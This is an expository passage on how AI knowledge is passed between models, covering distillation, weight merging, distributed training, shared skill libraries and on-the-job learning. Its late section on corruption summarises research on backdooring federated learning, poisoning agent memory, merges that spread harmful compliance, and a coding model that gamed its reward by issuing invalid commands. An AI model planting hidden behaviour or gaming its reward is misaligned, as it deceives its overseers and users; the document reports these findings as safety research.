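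Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment in a simpler form. Its student began at 60% on AIME 2024 and reached 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The lab estimated that continuing to train on a teacher's written answers would have taken 9 times as much computation, or 30 times as much if the developer first had to generate those answers. Both ratios depend on an extrapolation, because the lab did not run the longer training.

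None of these figures include training the teacher. Alibaba could spread that cost over the six smaller Qwen3 models it made by distillation, but a developer without its own teacher would have to distill from someone else's. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), a report on a small model for Chinese school mathematics, notes that on-policy distillation needs constant access to the teacher, usually to its weights. Using the large model DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher would have required at least one more server to run it. The developers instead used reinforcement learning alone, on a single server with eight GPUs, which took 13,109 GPU hours, or about $26,000 at $2 an hour.

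### Getting past the teacher

Distillation alone aims at the wrong target for a successor that is supposed to be better than the old model, because the measure *D* is lowest when the student is exactly like the teacher. Agarwal and colleagues saw this when they passed the skill of a DQN to a newer and deeper game-playing network. A student that only imitated the teacher ended up about as good as the teacher. One that also learned from its own game scores did better but soon stopped improving. The best results came from reducing the weight on imitation as training went on:

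total error = error in predicting its own scores + *λ* × difference from the teacher,

with *λ* shrinking over time. A version of the same network that began from random weights needed 50 million more frames, or 48 hours on a GPU, to catch up.

The head start does not always last. When the task was to make a simulated humanoid run, the student with a teacher was ahead for the first 10 million steps, but then the student without one caught up. Two teachers that played about equally well also produced students of different quality, so the student's result depended on more than the teacher's score.

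Another test involved steering a stratospheric balloon by moving it up and down between winds. The teacher had trained for 40 days on a large computer system, and each new agent trained for 10 to 12 hours. No agent that started from scratch matched the teacher. Two agents with new designs learned from the teacher, and one matched it while the other beat it. But training the teacher's own weights further worked best. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because the teacher had trained over a wider part of the world than the test simulator covered. Its weights may have held knowledge that seldom showed in its behavior on the new task, so students learning only from that behavior would have had little chance to pick it up.

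In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) used a smaller, older model to teach a larger, newer one. They first improved the small model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and recorded how its token probabilities changed. The large model then trained on its own answers, and their method strengthened the part of each update that lay along the same line as the small model's change.

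For example, suppose the student's own results give an update of (3, 4), and the teacher's change pointed along the first coordinate. The method multiplies that coordinate by 1.5, which gives (4.5, 4). If the student's results give (−3, 4) instead, the method also ends up multiplying the first coordinate by 1.5, which gives (−4.5, 4), but only after a warm-up period in which it strengthens updates that oppose the teacher's change less. The teacher can therefore speed up the student's learning without determining where the student ends up.

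Students trained this way reached the teacher's level with 33% to 67% fewer updates than with reinforcement learning alone. In mathematics, their scores averaged 51.9 over the course of training, compared with 39.4 for both reinforcement learning and ordinary on-policy distillation. Ordinary distillation improved quickly, then stalled near the teacher's score of 38.7. The models were small, with at most 14 billion weights, and each student came from the same model family as its teacher. The method also fails when a student gets every answer wrong, because then there is no update to strengthen.

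### What developers do between releases

Reports on recent models describe several of these methods in use together. Alibaba pretrained its Qwen3 models to predict text, using 36 trillion tokens. It then used older models for much of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Qwen2.5-72B removed unsuitable practice questions and scored some of the answers, and QwQ-32B generated worked solutions that first taught the largest new models to reason. The developers discarded solutions that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed. They also kept this stage short so that it wouldn't limit later gains from reinforcement learning. The smaller Qwen3 models skipped most of this process and learned from the larger ones instead.

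Alibaba used the same two-stage distillation for the small versions of its next image-and-text models, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The developers also had a preliminary checkpoint of the largest model try each candidate practice question 16 times, and they dropped those it never got right.

By 2026 distillation was no longer mainly a way to make small models. *How open models actually learn new abilities in 2026*, an article by the machine-learning infrastructure company VESSL AI, quotes technical reports from several Chinese developers. When DeepSeek moved from V3.2 to V4, it replaced an entire reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation from more than ten specialist teachers. Zhipu's GLM-5 learned from checkpoints of its own earlier training stages to recover skills that later stages had weakened. In both cases the teachers belonged to the same release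 as the student, so these examples show more about how developers assemble a model than about how they replace one.

It is harder to establish whether developers begin pretraining a new flagship from the previous one's weights. Xiaomi pretrained its MiMo-V2-Flash on 27 trillion tokens. A run that long suggests the model was trained from scratch, though a developer could also start one from old weights. Alibaba's largest open model went from a dense design with 72 billion weights to a mixture of experts with 235 billion, so the old weights would have needed conversion to fit. Large developers most likely pretrain from scratch when the design changes, and carry over knowledge through generated data, filtering and distillation.

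### What a derived model takes from its base

Developers with less money usually start from someone else's weights. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, argues that most language models in use outside the United States and China are adapted from a few pretrained families, including many that their makers present as national models. He lists five things that such a model takes from its base:

- what it knows, because models acquire facts mainly in pretraining, and adding new ones later can increase false answers
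- how it reads, meaning the tokenizer that splits text into tokens
- how it thinks, by which he means its associations, cultural defaults and opinions
- what nobody can see, such as memorized training data and hidden triggers for bad behavior
- whose it is, because the base model's license binds the models made from it

Câmara measured only the second of these himself. He ran 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights through seven tokenizers in 31 languages. Even the newest commercial tokenizer, from 2024, needed 6.8 times as many tokens for Amharic as for English, so a user who pays by the token pays 6.8 times as much for the same text. Ordinary further training on Amharic does not change that, and a new tokenizer would require relearning the model's input layer.

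For the other four he relies on earlier studies and the text of a license. He discloses that he founded a company that develops competing models. His claim that later training mostly changes style and format seems too strong for reasoning skills. Park and colleagues' student models began at an average of 5% on four kinds of logic puzzle and averaged 55% over the course of training, without any new pretraining. His claim is more plausible for factual knowledge.

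How much a successor inherits depends on the method. A warm start passes on the older model's tokenizer, license, knowledge, opinions and unwanted traits, unless the developer takes steps to remove something. A new model trained only on the older model's answers can have its own tokenizer, and may not be bound by the older model's license, depending on the terms for using its output. It can still pick up some of the older model's knowledge and opinions, and sometimes its unwanted traits.

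### The case for starting afresh

The method that takes the least computation to train a successor may not produce the best one. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained on the whole dataset from the start, but they did worse on new images. This seems to conflict with the Net2Net result, in which the enlarged network lost no accuracy. A possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues' small network had already trained on the full dataset, so it could not have learned patterns that suited only part of it.

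Ash and Adams proposed a remedy called shrink and perturb. Before training resumes, the developer multiplies every weight by a number below 1 and adds a little noise. With a factor of 0.4, a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.32 plus or minus a small random amount. This keeps much of the old network's knowledge but makes it easier to change, and it closed most of the gap in their tests. Those tests used small datasets that the networks went through many times. Large language models train on most of their data only a few times, so the harm could be smaller for them.

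A network that trains for a very long time can also lose its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained standard networks on long sequences of new tasks. The networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. The same thing may have happened when Agarwal and colleagues kept training one of their humanoid controllers. Its performance collapsed after 15 million steps, and they suggest lost capacity as a possible cause.

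Dohare and colleagues preserved their networks' ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a small number of the least-used units to random weights, without wiping out the rest of the network. Their experiments do not show that one or two handovers would do much damage, because their networks went through far more changes of task than that. But the finding matters for Sutton's own proposal, because an agent that learns throughout its life and then passes on its weights could hand over a reduced ability to learn along with a great deal of knowledge. Distilling into a fresh network might avoid this, since the student gets the old network's behavior without its weights.

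AlphaZero is the best-known success of starting from scratch. Its predecessor AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go in 2016, first learned to imitate human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. AlphaZero used no human games and became the stronger player. Sutton told Patel that this was why it was better, and asked why anyone would bring in other agents' expertise when learning from experience had worked so well. That is hard to reconcile with his hope of copying one agent's knowledge into the next as a starting point. He did allow that prior knowledge can be useful when the learner can check it, for example against a reward. But AlphaGo could check what it had learned from people against wins and losses, and AlphaZero still surpassed it.

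AlphaZero is weaker evidence against inheriting from another AI system. It dropped human games, which are limited by how well people play, rather than the weights of an earlier program. Patel pointed out that the two systems also had different architectures, and Berner and colleagues note that AlphaZero used search during training to find better moves to learn from, which could account for much of the improvement. Go also has exact rules, so a program can play against itself as often as its owner can afford. Relearning everything is much more expensive for a system that must learn from real balloon flights.

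## Combining what separate copies have learned

A company with a hundred balloons could fly them all at once, with a copy of the same controller steering each one. The copies would meet different winds and learn different things. If the company could then merge what the copies had learned, it would have a hundred flights' worth of experience in one model in the time it takes to make a single flight. People cannot merge what they know in this way, and Hinton counts the ability to do so as a huge advantage of digital systems over brains.

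### Hinton's claim in bits

In the method Hinton describes, copies that have studied different data all adopt the average of their weight changes. He calls this "very democratic" in an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, and says that copies of a model with a trillion weights exchange on the order of a trillion bits. He often contrasts this with speech, and puts a sentence at about 100 bits. That figure is reasonable for a sentence of 20 words, which has about 100 letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit per letter, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before.

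By these figures, one exchange between copies transfers as many bits as ten billion sentences. The University of Bristol's summary of Hinton's 2025 lecture makes the more cautious claim that digital systems are "millions of times more efficient than us" at sharing information. But the number of bits sent doesn't measure how much knowledge is shared, because a copy that had learned nothing since the last exchange could still send a trillion numbers.

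Researchers have measured how much information a weight can hold. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), trained models on invented biographies and counted the facts the models could recall. The models stored about 2 bits per weight if they saw each fact 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit if they saw it 100 times. John Morris and colleagues, in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), used random data, which has no patterns to exploit, and measured about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised their figure only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weights file hold no facts.

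At 2 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights can hold 2 trillion bits. Two of Hinton's trillion-bit messages would fill it if they contained only new knowledge, but training a large model involves many thousands of such exchanges.

What a copy has seen sets a tighter limit. If a model gives the next token a probability of one in four, that token provides 2 bits of new information. A copy that reads 100,000 tokens in a day's work, each this surprising on average, takes in at most 200,000 bits. Many of those bits only reflect how someone happened to phrase an email. In speech, 200,000 bits is 2,000 sentences, which a person could say in about three hours. With 10,000 copies, the total is 2 billion bits, which would take a person more than three years to hear, listening day and night. Copies therefore have a large advantage over people, mostly because so many of them can share at once.

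Hinton's comparison may understate an advantage of the copies. Scott's chess grandmaster could not put his skill into words, but a balloon controller's weights include whatever it has learned about reacting to a gust.

### Averaging at every step

The procedure Hinton describes is how labs already train large models on many chips. All the copies start with the same weights. Each one finds the slopes of the error on its own batch of examples. The copies average their slopes and all take the same step, so their weights are still identical afterward. For two copies with errors *E*₁ and *E*₂,

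∂/∂*w* [(*E*₁ + *E*₂) / 2] = (∂*E*₁/∂*w* + ∂*E*₂/∂*w*) / 2.

The left side is the slope a single machine would find if it processed both batches itself. If the two slopes are 0.6 and 0.2, both copies use 0.4. This is ordinary training of one model with the work split between machines, so the copies have no separate learning to merge.

Averaging also dilutes what only one copy has seen. If only one copy in a thousand comes across a fact, that copy's slope counts for a thousandth of the step, and the fact may have to turn up many more times before the model learns it. So a copy doesn't always gain everything the others have learned.

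The copies also have to communicate at every step. Sending a trillion 16-bit numbers took 160 seconds in the earlier example, usually far longer than the step's computation, so labs put the chips close together and connect them with much faster links. Copies working in different companies and countries could not communicate this often, so they would have to train separately for a while and combine their weights later.

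### When the copies have trained apart

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. One example is a two-unit network that should output a number's distance from zero, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. Each unit multiplies the input by its single weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then adds the two results.

| | Weights | Output for 3 | Output for −3 |
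|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 1, −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second network | −1, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Their average | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy A | 1.1, −0.9 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Copy B | 0.9, −1.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Their average | 1, −1 | 3 | 3 |

The first two networks are both perfect, but their units have swapped roles. The first unit handles positive numbers in one network and negative numbers in the other, so averaging the weights cancels both units. Copies A and B, by contrast, might have started from the same partly trained weights, say 0.8 and −0.7. Their units kept the same roles, and each copy's small errors went in a different direction, so the average is better than either copy.

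Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google found both effects in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017). They trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, giving each network its own 600 examples. When the two started from different random weights, averaging their trained weights produced a bad network. When they started from the same random weights, the averaged network did much better on the full dataset than either network alone.

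Larger networks need more than a shared random start. A standard test is to move in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and measure the error along the way. If the error stays low, the networks have linear mode connectivity. The first two networks in the table fail this test. A quarter of the way along, the weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and the output for 3 is only 1.5.

Jonathan Frankle and colleagues used the test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). They trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. For a small image classifier, the copies stayed connected if they were made after about the first 3% of the run. A larger one had to train for about 20% of the run before copying. Copies made earlier had a region of high error between them, even though they had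 started with identical weights and seen the same images.

Part of the problem is permutation symmetry, which is the swapping of jobs in the table. Anyone can reorder the units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing what the network computes. A layer of only ten units has about 3.6 million possible orders, and two networks trained from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different ones. Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues, in *Git Re-Basin* (2022), matched the units of two independently trained image classifiers and reordered one network to fit the other. They could then average the two with no increase in error, but only when the networks were many times wider than usual. Reordering also can't help where two networks have solved a problem in different ways, because there may be no matching units.

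### Meeting every 500 steps

Copies of a model can train separately for some time if they are regularly recombined. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on language models in *DiLoCo* (2023). Eight copies of a partly trained model each trained for 500 steps on texts about a different group of subjects. The researchers then averaged the copies' total changes, applied the result to the shared model with some momentum from earlier rounds, and restarted every copy from the updated weights.

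The measure was perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model's prediction of the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 16 equally likely tokens.

| Training | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| One machine, normal amount of data | 16.23 |
| Eight machines, averaging at every step | 15.30 |
| Eight machines, averaging every 500 steps | 15.02 |
| One machine, training eight times as long | 14.72 |

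Copies that combined what they had learned 500 times less often did no worse here. The last row suggests that experience gathered in parallel may be less useful than the same amount gathered in sequence, since a single learner can build each step on all the earlier ones. The sequential run took eight times as long, however.

Those models had only 150 million weights. In *Streaming DiLoCo* (2025), Douillard and colleagues scaled the method up to billions. The copies sent one part of the network at a time, kept training while they sent it, and used only 4 bits per number. They reached similar quality with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In another 2025 paper, Zachary Charles and colleagues found that the method does better relative to averaging at every step as models get larger. The company Prime Intellect had already used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion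 weights, on machines on three continents.

This is good evidence that copies don't need to be in constant contact. But in every case the copies had the same goal, predicting text, and they returned to identical weights after a short time apart. A copy that had practiced law for a year would be much harder to combine with the others.

### Merging specialists

The closest experiments involve fine-tuning, in which developers train copies of a pretrained model further on particular tasks. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues, in *Model soups* (2022), fine-tuned 72 copies of an image model on one task with different training settings. The best copy classified 80.4% of images correctly, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 72 got 80.0%. When the researchers added copies to the average one at a time and kept only those that helped, the merged model got 81.0%. Running the merged model takes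 no more computation than running one copy.

Copies that have learned different tasks need another method, because a plain average shrinks what each has learned. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues subtracted the original weights from each specialist's weights to get a list of changes, which they called a task vector. They then added several task vectors to the original model:

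merged weights = original weights + *λ* × (sum of the task vectors),

choosing *λ* by trial. Models that combined two image tasks kept about 99% of the specialists' accuracy on average. The best model that combined eight kept about 91%.

The loss comes from interference. Suppose training on one task raises a certain weight by 0.4 and training on another lowers it by 0.3. The average is a rise of 0.05, which suits neither task. *TIES-Merging* (Prateek Yadav and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that discards the smallest changes, picks the direction with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes in that direction. In this example, it would raise the weight by 0.4 and discard the second task's change.

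On eight image tasks with a fairly small model, eight separate specialists averaged 90.5% accuracy. A plain average of their weights scored 65.8%, and TIES-Merging raised this to 72.4%. A single model trained on the data from all eight tasks scored 88.9%, so the network had room for nearly everything the specialists had learned, but averaging their weights lost much of it. A company that can collect its copies' data would do better to train one model on all of it, though this takes more computation, and the people the copies work for would have to let the company collect the data.

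### Pooling what deployed systems learn

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, combines experience this way to update its coding model, Composer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then computes one update to the weights, tests the new checkpoint for regressions, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison test on real users, the updated model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

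Cursor trains each new checkpoint on interactions with the one just before it. Jackson and colleagues say older data would make training harder. The instances don't learn separately, so there are no weights to merge. The gains are modest, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder of Oak Lab with him, described the drawback in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview with both men. He said someone who wants to teach the model something specific competes with 100,000 other people who want to teach it other things. Javed wants to train his own version and doesn't care about knowledge from everyone else. He said Cursor needs large batches from many users because an update based on one example would damage what the model already knows. A fact that matters at only one company would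 get very little weight in such a batch.

Other developers leave the weights unchanged and pool written instructions. AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, often rely on skills, which are files that describe a procedure and sometimes include programs to run. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that agents working for different users keep rediscovering the same solutions. An agent might work out the right format for a command after several failures, and the next user's agent then has to work it out from scratch.

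SkillClaw uploads the record of each session and groups the sessions by the skill they used. If a skill worked for one user but not for another, comparing their sessions shows where the skill fails. A language model reads each group and decides whether to revise the skill, write a new one or do nothing. At night, the system runs the old and new versions on tasks from that day and keeps the new one only if it does better. In the morning, every agent gets the updated skill library.

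Ma and colleagues report substantial improvements from a simulation of eight users over six days. They argue that the library cannot get worse, because the system accepts only improvements. This holds only for the tasks the system tried that night, and only if the model comparing the results judges them correctly. That model, Qwen3-Max, also did the tasks and rewrote the skills. Skills that pass can still go stale later as tasks, tools and the underlying models change, according to *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of such libraries.

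Companies have started to offer shared skill libraries as a service. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) describes one product that automatically turns a successful session into a tested skill, and another that lets teams store and evaluate skills in one place. *SkillsVote* (2026) proposes stricter rules for adding skills to a library. It splits each session into smaller tasks, works out which skill was responsible for each result, and admits only successful discoveries that others could reuse.

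A skill of 1,000 words contains about 5,000 bits by Shannon's estimate, the same as fifty of Hinton's sentences. These agents share what they learn through language, which Hinton considers slow but which seems to be enough for many purposes. Language also avoids the problems of merging. Models with completely different designs can read the same skill, and people can check, correct or delete it.

### One learner in every job

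In *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel imagines a company in which AI systems do all the work. A central AI, which he calls mega-Sundar after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, sends out specialized copies of itself and reabsorbs what they learn from every customer conversation and engineering decision. Patel compares this to Tesla's driving software, which learns from millions of drivers, but thinks a firm need not rely on averaging. The central AI could also learn from written summaries, the copies' internal representations, or direct edits to its weights that insert a particular insight.

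He argues that human societies accumulate knowledge faster when more people exchange ideas more freely, and that such a firm would have a huge population and perfect exchange. He says every bit of tacit knowledge from millions of copies would be "perfectly preserved". The merging experiments don't support that claim. Even the best of those merges, which covered only eight tasks, lost some of what the specialist models had learned, and he is describing millions of copies.

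Patel gives 25% odds that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work. He concedes in a footnote that copies might do better to communicate in discrete tokens than to share everything, because a narrow channel forces them to compress information into something useful. Shuvaev and colleagues' cheetah simulation is consistent with this, since the compressed version adapted faster than the exact copy.

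Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described a similar future to Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He compared superintelligence to "a superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and could be sent off to become a programmer or a doctor, rather than a finished mind that can already do every job. Deployment would include a period of trial and error.

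Patel added the idea of merging. He said that if instances of one model learned every job at the same time and then combined their learning, the model would in effect become superintelligent without improving its own software. Sutskever answered that rapid economic growth was possible, but he didn't say whether the instances could be combined.

Later in the interview, however, Sutskever predicted that AI companies would specialize. One might become very good at litigation, for example, and others would decide that it wasn't worth learning all of that again. Patel objected that the first company with such a learner could put an instance in every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way.

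The experiments leave the question open. Merging specialists' weights works badly enough that one company might struggle to combine what its instances know about every job. But a single model trained on all the data nearly matched the eight specialists, which supports Patel's view, at least for a company that can get the data. A law firm may not want its AI supplier to learn from its cases and then sell that experience to its rivals. Sutton and Javed expect many minds of a single design, because they think the world contains too much for any one system to learn.

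### What a returning copy might bring back

In his 2025 interview, which Patel published as *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, Sutton asked how an AI should use extra computing power. It could make itself more capable, or it could create a copy and send it to the other side of the planet to learn something new and report back. Sutton didn't know which would be better, partly because the copy might have changed too much to go back into the original.

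Research on linear mode connectivity shows that two sets of weights can each work well even when their average does not. This is more likely when the copies separate early or train for different purposes. Nobody has shown how long a copy could learn on its own in the world and still merge well with the original. Without merging, the original could still learn from the copy through distillation, from the data the copy collected, or from a report the copy wrote.

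Sutton's other worry was corruption, which he thought would become a major issue. This worry applies even if merging works perfectly. An AI might read in everything its copy learned about Indonesia, but that material could contain viruses or hidden goals, and could change the AI or take it over. Sutton told Patel that "you can lose your mind this way". He asked how cybersecurity would work when digital minds can split up and recombine.

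Existing AI systems face this risk too. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied systems in which many participants train copies of a model and average the results. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), they showed that a single participant could give the shared model a hidden behavior while the model still did its normal task well. Averaging dilutes each participant's changes, but it offers less protection than one might expect because a participant can anticipate the dilution and compensate for it.

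Contamination can also be accidental. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hasan Hammoud and colleagues merged language models with different skills, including some models that were more likely to answer harmful requests. Common merging methods passed on this tendency along with the skills. Composer learned unwanted behavior from its own reward. Cursor at first discarded any session in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one when it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed both problems and corrected the rewards, but a company that updates a shared model every few hours has little time to notice such problems before everyone is using it.

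Shared memory has the same weakness. *AgentPoison* (2024) reports that altering less than 0.1% of the entries in an agent's memory was enough to steer it into harmful actions in most of the cases an attacker chose, with almost no effect on its ordinary work. People can read a library of skills, unlike weights, but few will read thousands of entries that change every night. A check like SkillClaw's compares how well two versions do a task, so it could approve a skill that does the task better but also does something unwanted in a situation nobody tested.

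Hammoud and colleagues found a partial remedy. To decide how much of each model went into the merge, they used data that included examples of harmful requests and proper refusals. The merged models kept both their skills and their refusals. This works for faults people have thought to look for, but Sutton's hidden goals would be harder to catch because nobody would know which examples to include.

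## What each copy still has to learn for itself

Even a model with the experience of every earlier copy would lack information about a new workplace, such as who approves purchases and which of two conflicting spreadsheets people trust. Some of this knowledge is private to the workplace, some is newer than the model, and some is tacit, meaning that the people who have it could not write it down. A developer cannot put this knowledge into the weights in advance. If it makes up most of what a worker needs, copying saves far less time than one would expect from the 160-second transfer.

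### The big world hypothesis

Javed and Sutton gave a general form of this objection in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In many problems, the world is vastly larger than the agent that has to act in it.
2. The agent therefore cannot observe everything relevant, or store the best action for every situation, and has to make do with an approximation.
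3. The best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in, so the agent should keep adjusting it.
4. Bigger computers won't solve this, because the world contains those computers too and becomes more complicated as they improve.

The third premise holds even if the world never changes. Suppose a delivery robot can store only one number and switches every 50 trips between two districts, where trips take 10 minutes in one and 20 in the other. The best fixed estimate is 15 minutes, which is off by 5 minutes on every trip. If the robot instead stores the length of its last trip, it is off by 10 minutes once in 50 trips, or 0.2 minutes on average. But if it could store two numbers and tell the districts apart, it would have nothing to relearn. The argument is therefore weaker the closer the agent's capacity comes to what the job requires.

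*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) treats the agent as part of its environment, which must then have more capacity than the agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a small agent must choose well which information to take in, keep and discard.

No agent can know everything, but one office's procedures might fit in a few hundred pages, which is very little for a model with a trillion weights. For a single job, lack of access to information matters more than lack of room to store it, since even a larger network wouldn't contain a decision that somebody made yesterday.

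Patel makes the more practical version of the argument. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in June 2025 he called language models' inability to keep learning a "huge huge problem". He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he notes that people often say a new employee takes six months to become net productive. In that time the employee learns things like how the organization fits together and what commonly goes wrong there, which Patel thinks no developer can fit into a training run shared by all customers.

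### Four ways to learn on the job

A deployed system can learn through its context window, written notes, retrieval or changes to its weights.

| Method | What lasts | Main cost | How to copy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Nothing, once the conversation ends, unless someone saves it | Memory and computation for every token | Copy the text |
| Notes | The files, until someone deletes them | Writing, reading and correcting them | Copy the files |
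| Retrieval | The stored documents | Searching, and sometimes missing the right entry | Copy the documents and the index |
| Changed weights | The change, until later training overwrites it | Training, and damage to older knowledge | Copy the weights to a model of the same design |

The context window is the text a model can take into account when it writes the next token, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A model can learn a new rule from a single example there. To avoid reprocessing the text for every new token, the model stores intermediate results in a cache. According to Patel, this cache takes up 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, an older open model. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore needs 32 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens needs 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model's weights.

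The text itself is much smaller than the cache. A hundred thousand tokens of English take up about half a megabyte, and any other model with a long enough context window can read them. The cache is useful only to an instance with the same weights, but copying it saves that instance from processing the text again. If nobody saves either one, the learning is lost. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, the inability to form new lasting memories.

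A model can carry selected knowledge into later conversations by keeping notes. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, these notes are files stored on the customer's own systems, so the customer decides who may copy them. In a 2025 internal test on search tasks, Anthropic found that combining this tool with automatic removal of old material from the context improved performance by 39%.

When there is too much to read, the system has to search. Anthropic tried this with about 350,000 internal files from a software company it had bought, totaling about 420 million tokens. At 320 kilobytes per token, a cache for that much text would take 134 terabytes. Anthropic's model Opus 5 spent 128 sessions turning the files into a wiki of linked pages on different subjects. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the work by 机器之心, reports that answers to 25 questions met 53% of the grading criteria with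 search alone, at most 48% with the wiki alone, and 61% with both.

A system can store the right entry and still fail to retrieve it. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. Its software picked six entries before receiving the puzzle, so it retrieved the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when that rule was available.

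### Changing the weights

Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by having one beginner try it and write down what went wrong, then giving those notes to the next beginner. Training can store such skills in a model's weights, but it usually needs far more examples than one workplace provides. Patel points out that Cursor's autocomplete model learns from over 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective.

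One possible way around this is on-policy self-distillation, in which a model serves as its own teacher. The teacher has the notes or conversation from a long stretch of work in its context, and the student is the same model without them. Suppose the teacher has learned that a laboratory collects samples on Tuesdays and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.9, while the student gives it 0.2. Training moves the student's probability toward the teacher's until the student can answer without the notes. The method needs no outside score, but the student also learns the teacher's mistakes.

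A developer can store a local change separately from the main model. In *LoRA* (2021), Edward Hu and colleagues froze a model's original weights and trained a small set of additional ones. For GPT-3, this reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can send that file to another instance in a fraction of a second, but the file works only with the model it was made for. When the developer replaces that model, the customer can keep the notes but has to train the small file again.

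### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on new material can damage what it learned earlier, often severely. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It differs from the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues studied, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things.

A network with two weights is enough to show how learning something new can spoil an old answer. The network multiplies two inputs by its weights and adds the results. It has learned to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into 1, using weights of 0.5 and 0.5. Now someone trains it to turn 1 and 0 into 1. The second input is zero, so only the first weight affects the answer, and training raises it to 1. The network gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one is now 1.5. Weights of 1 and 0 would have handled both cases, but training on the new case alone did nothing to preserve the old answer.

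In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues measured how much a language model forgets when it learns something new. They taught the model new facts and then retested it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when they trained all its weights and by 71% when they used LoRA. Their own method gave the model a large table of memory slots and changed only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. With this method the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

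A more familiar remedy for forgetting is to mix old examples with the new ones. This takes extra computation, and the customer seldom has the developer's original training data. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that attempts to update weights at runtime will either cause forgetting or change the model very little, and proposes long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation instead. Lin and colleagues' result suggests that this prediction is too pessimistic about forgetting, although they didn't test a model that had to keep learning for months in a real job.

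### How well current agents learn

An agent that does well on its hundredth task may simply have been good from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore ran each system twice on the same sequence of tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start every time. They measured

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

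If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, it has captured 25% of the possible improvement.

In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. An agent that works this out early needs fewer queries later. Halfway through, someone reorganizes the database, and part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five tests include forecasting sales, working in an unfamiliar codebase and playing poker.

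The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history kept in context, gained 25.4% across all six. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept notes instead. A more elaborate memory system gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most, at $62.80 per run. Some agents held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues did not test systems that change their weights, and their sequences contain only tens of tasks.

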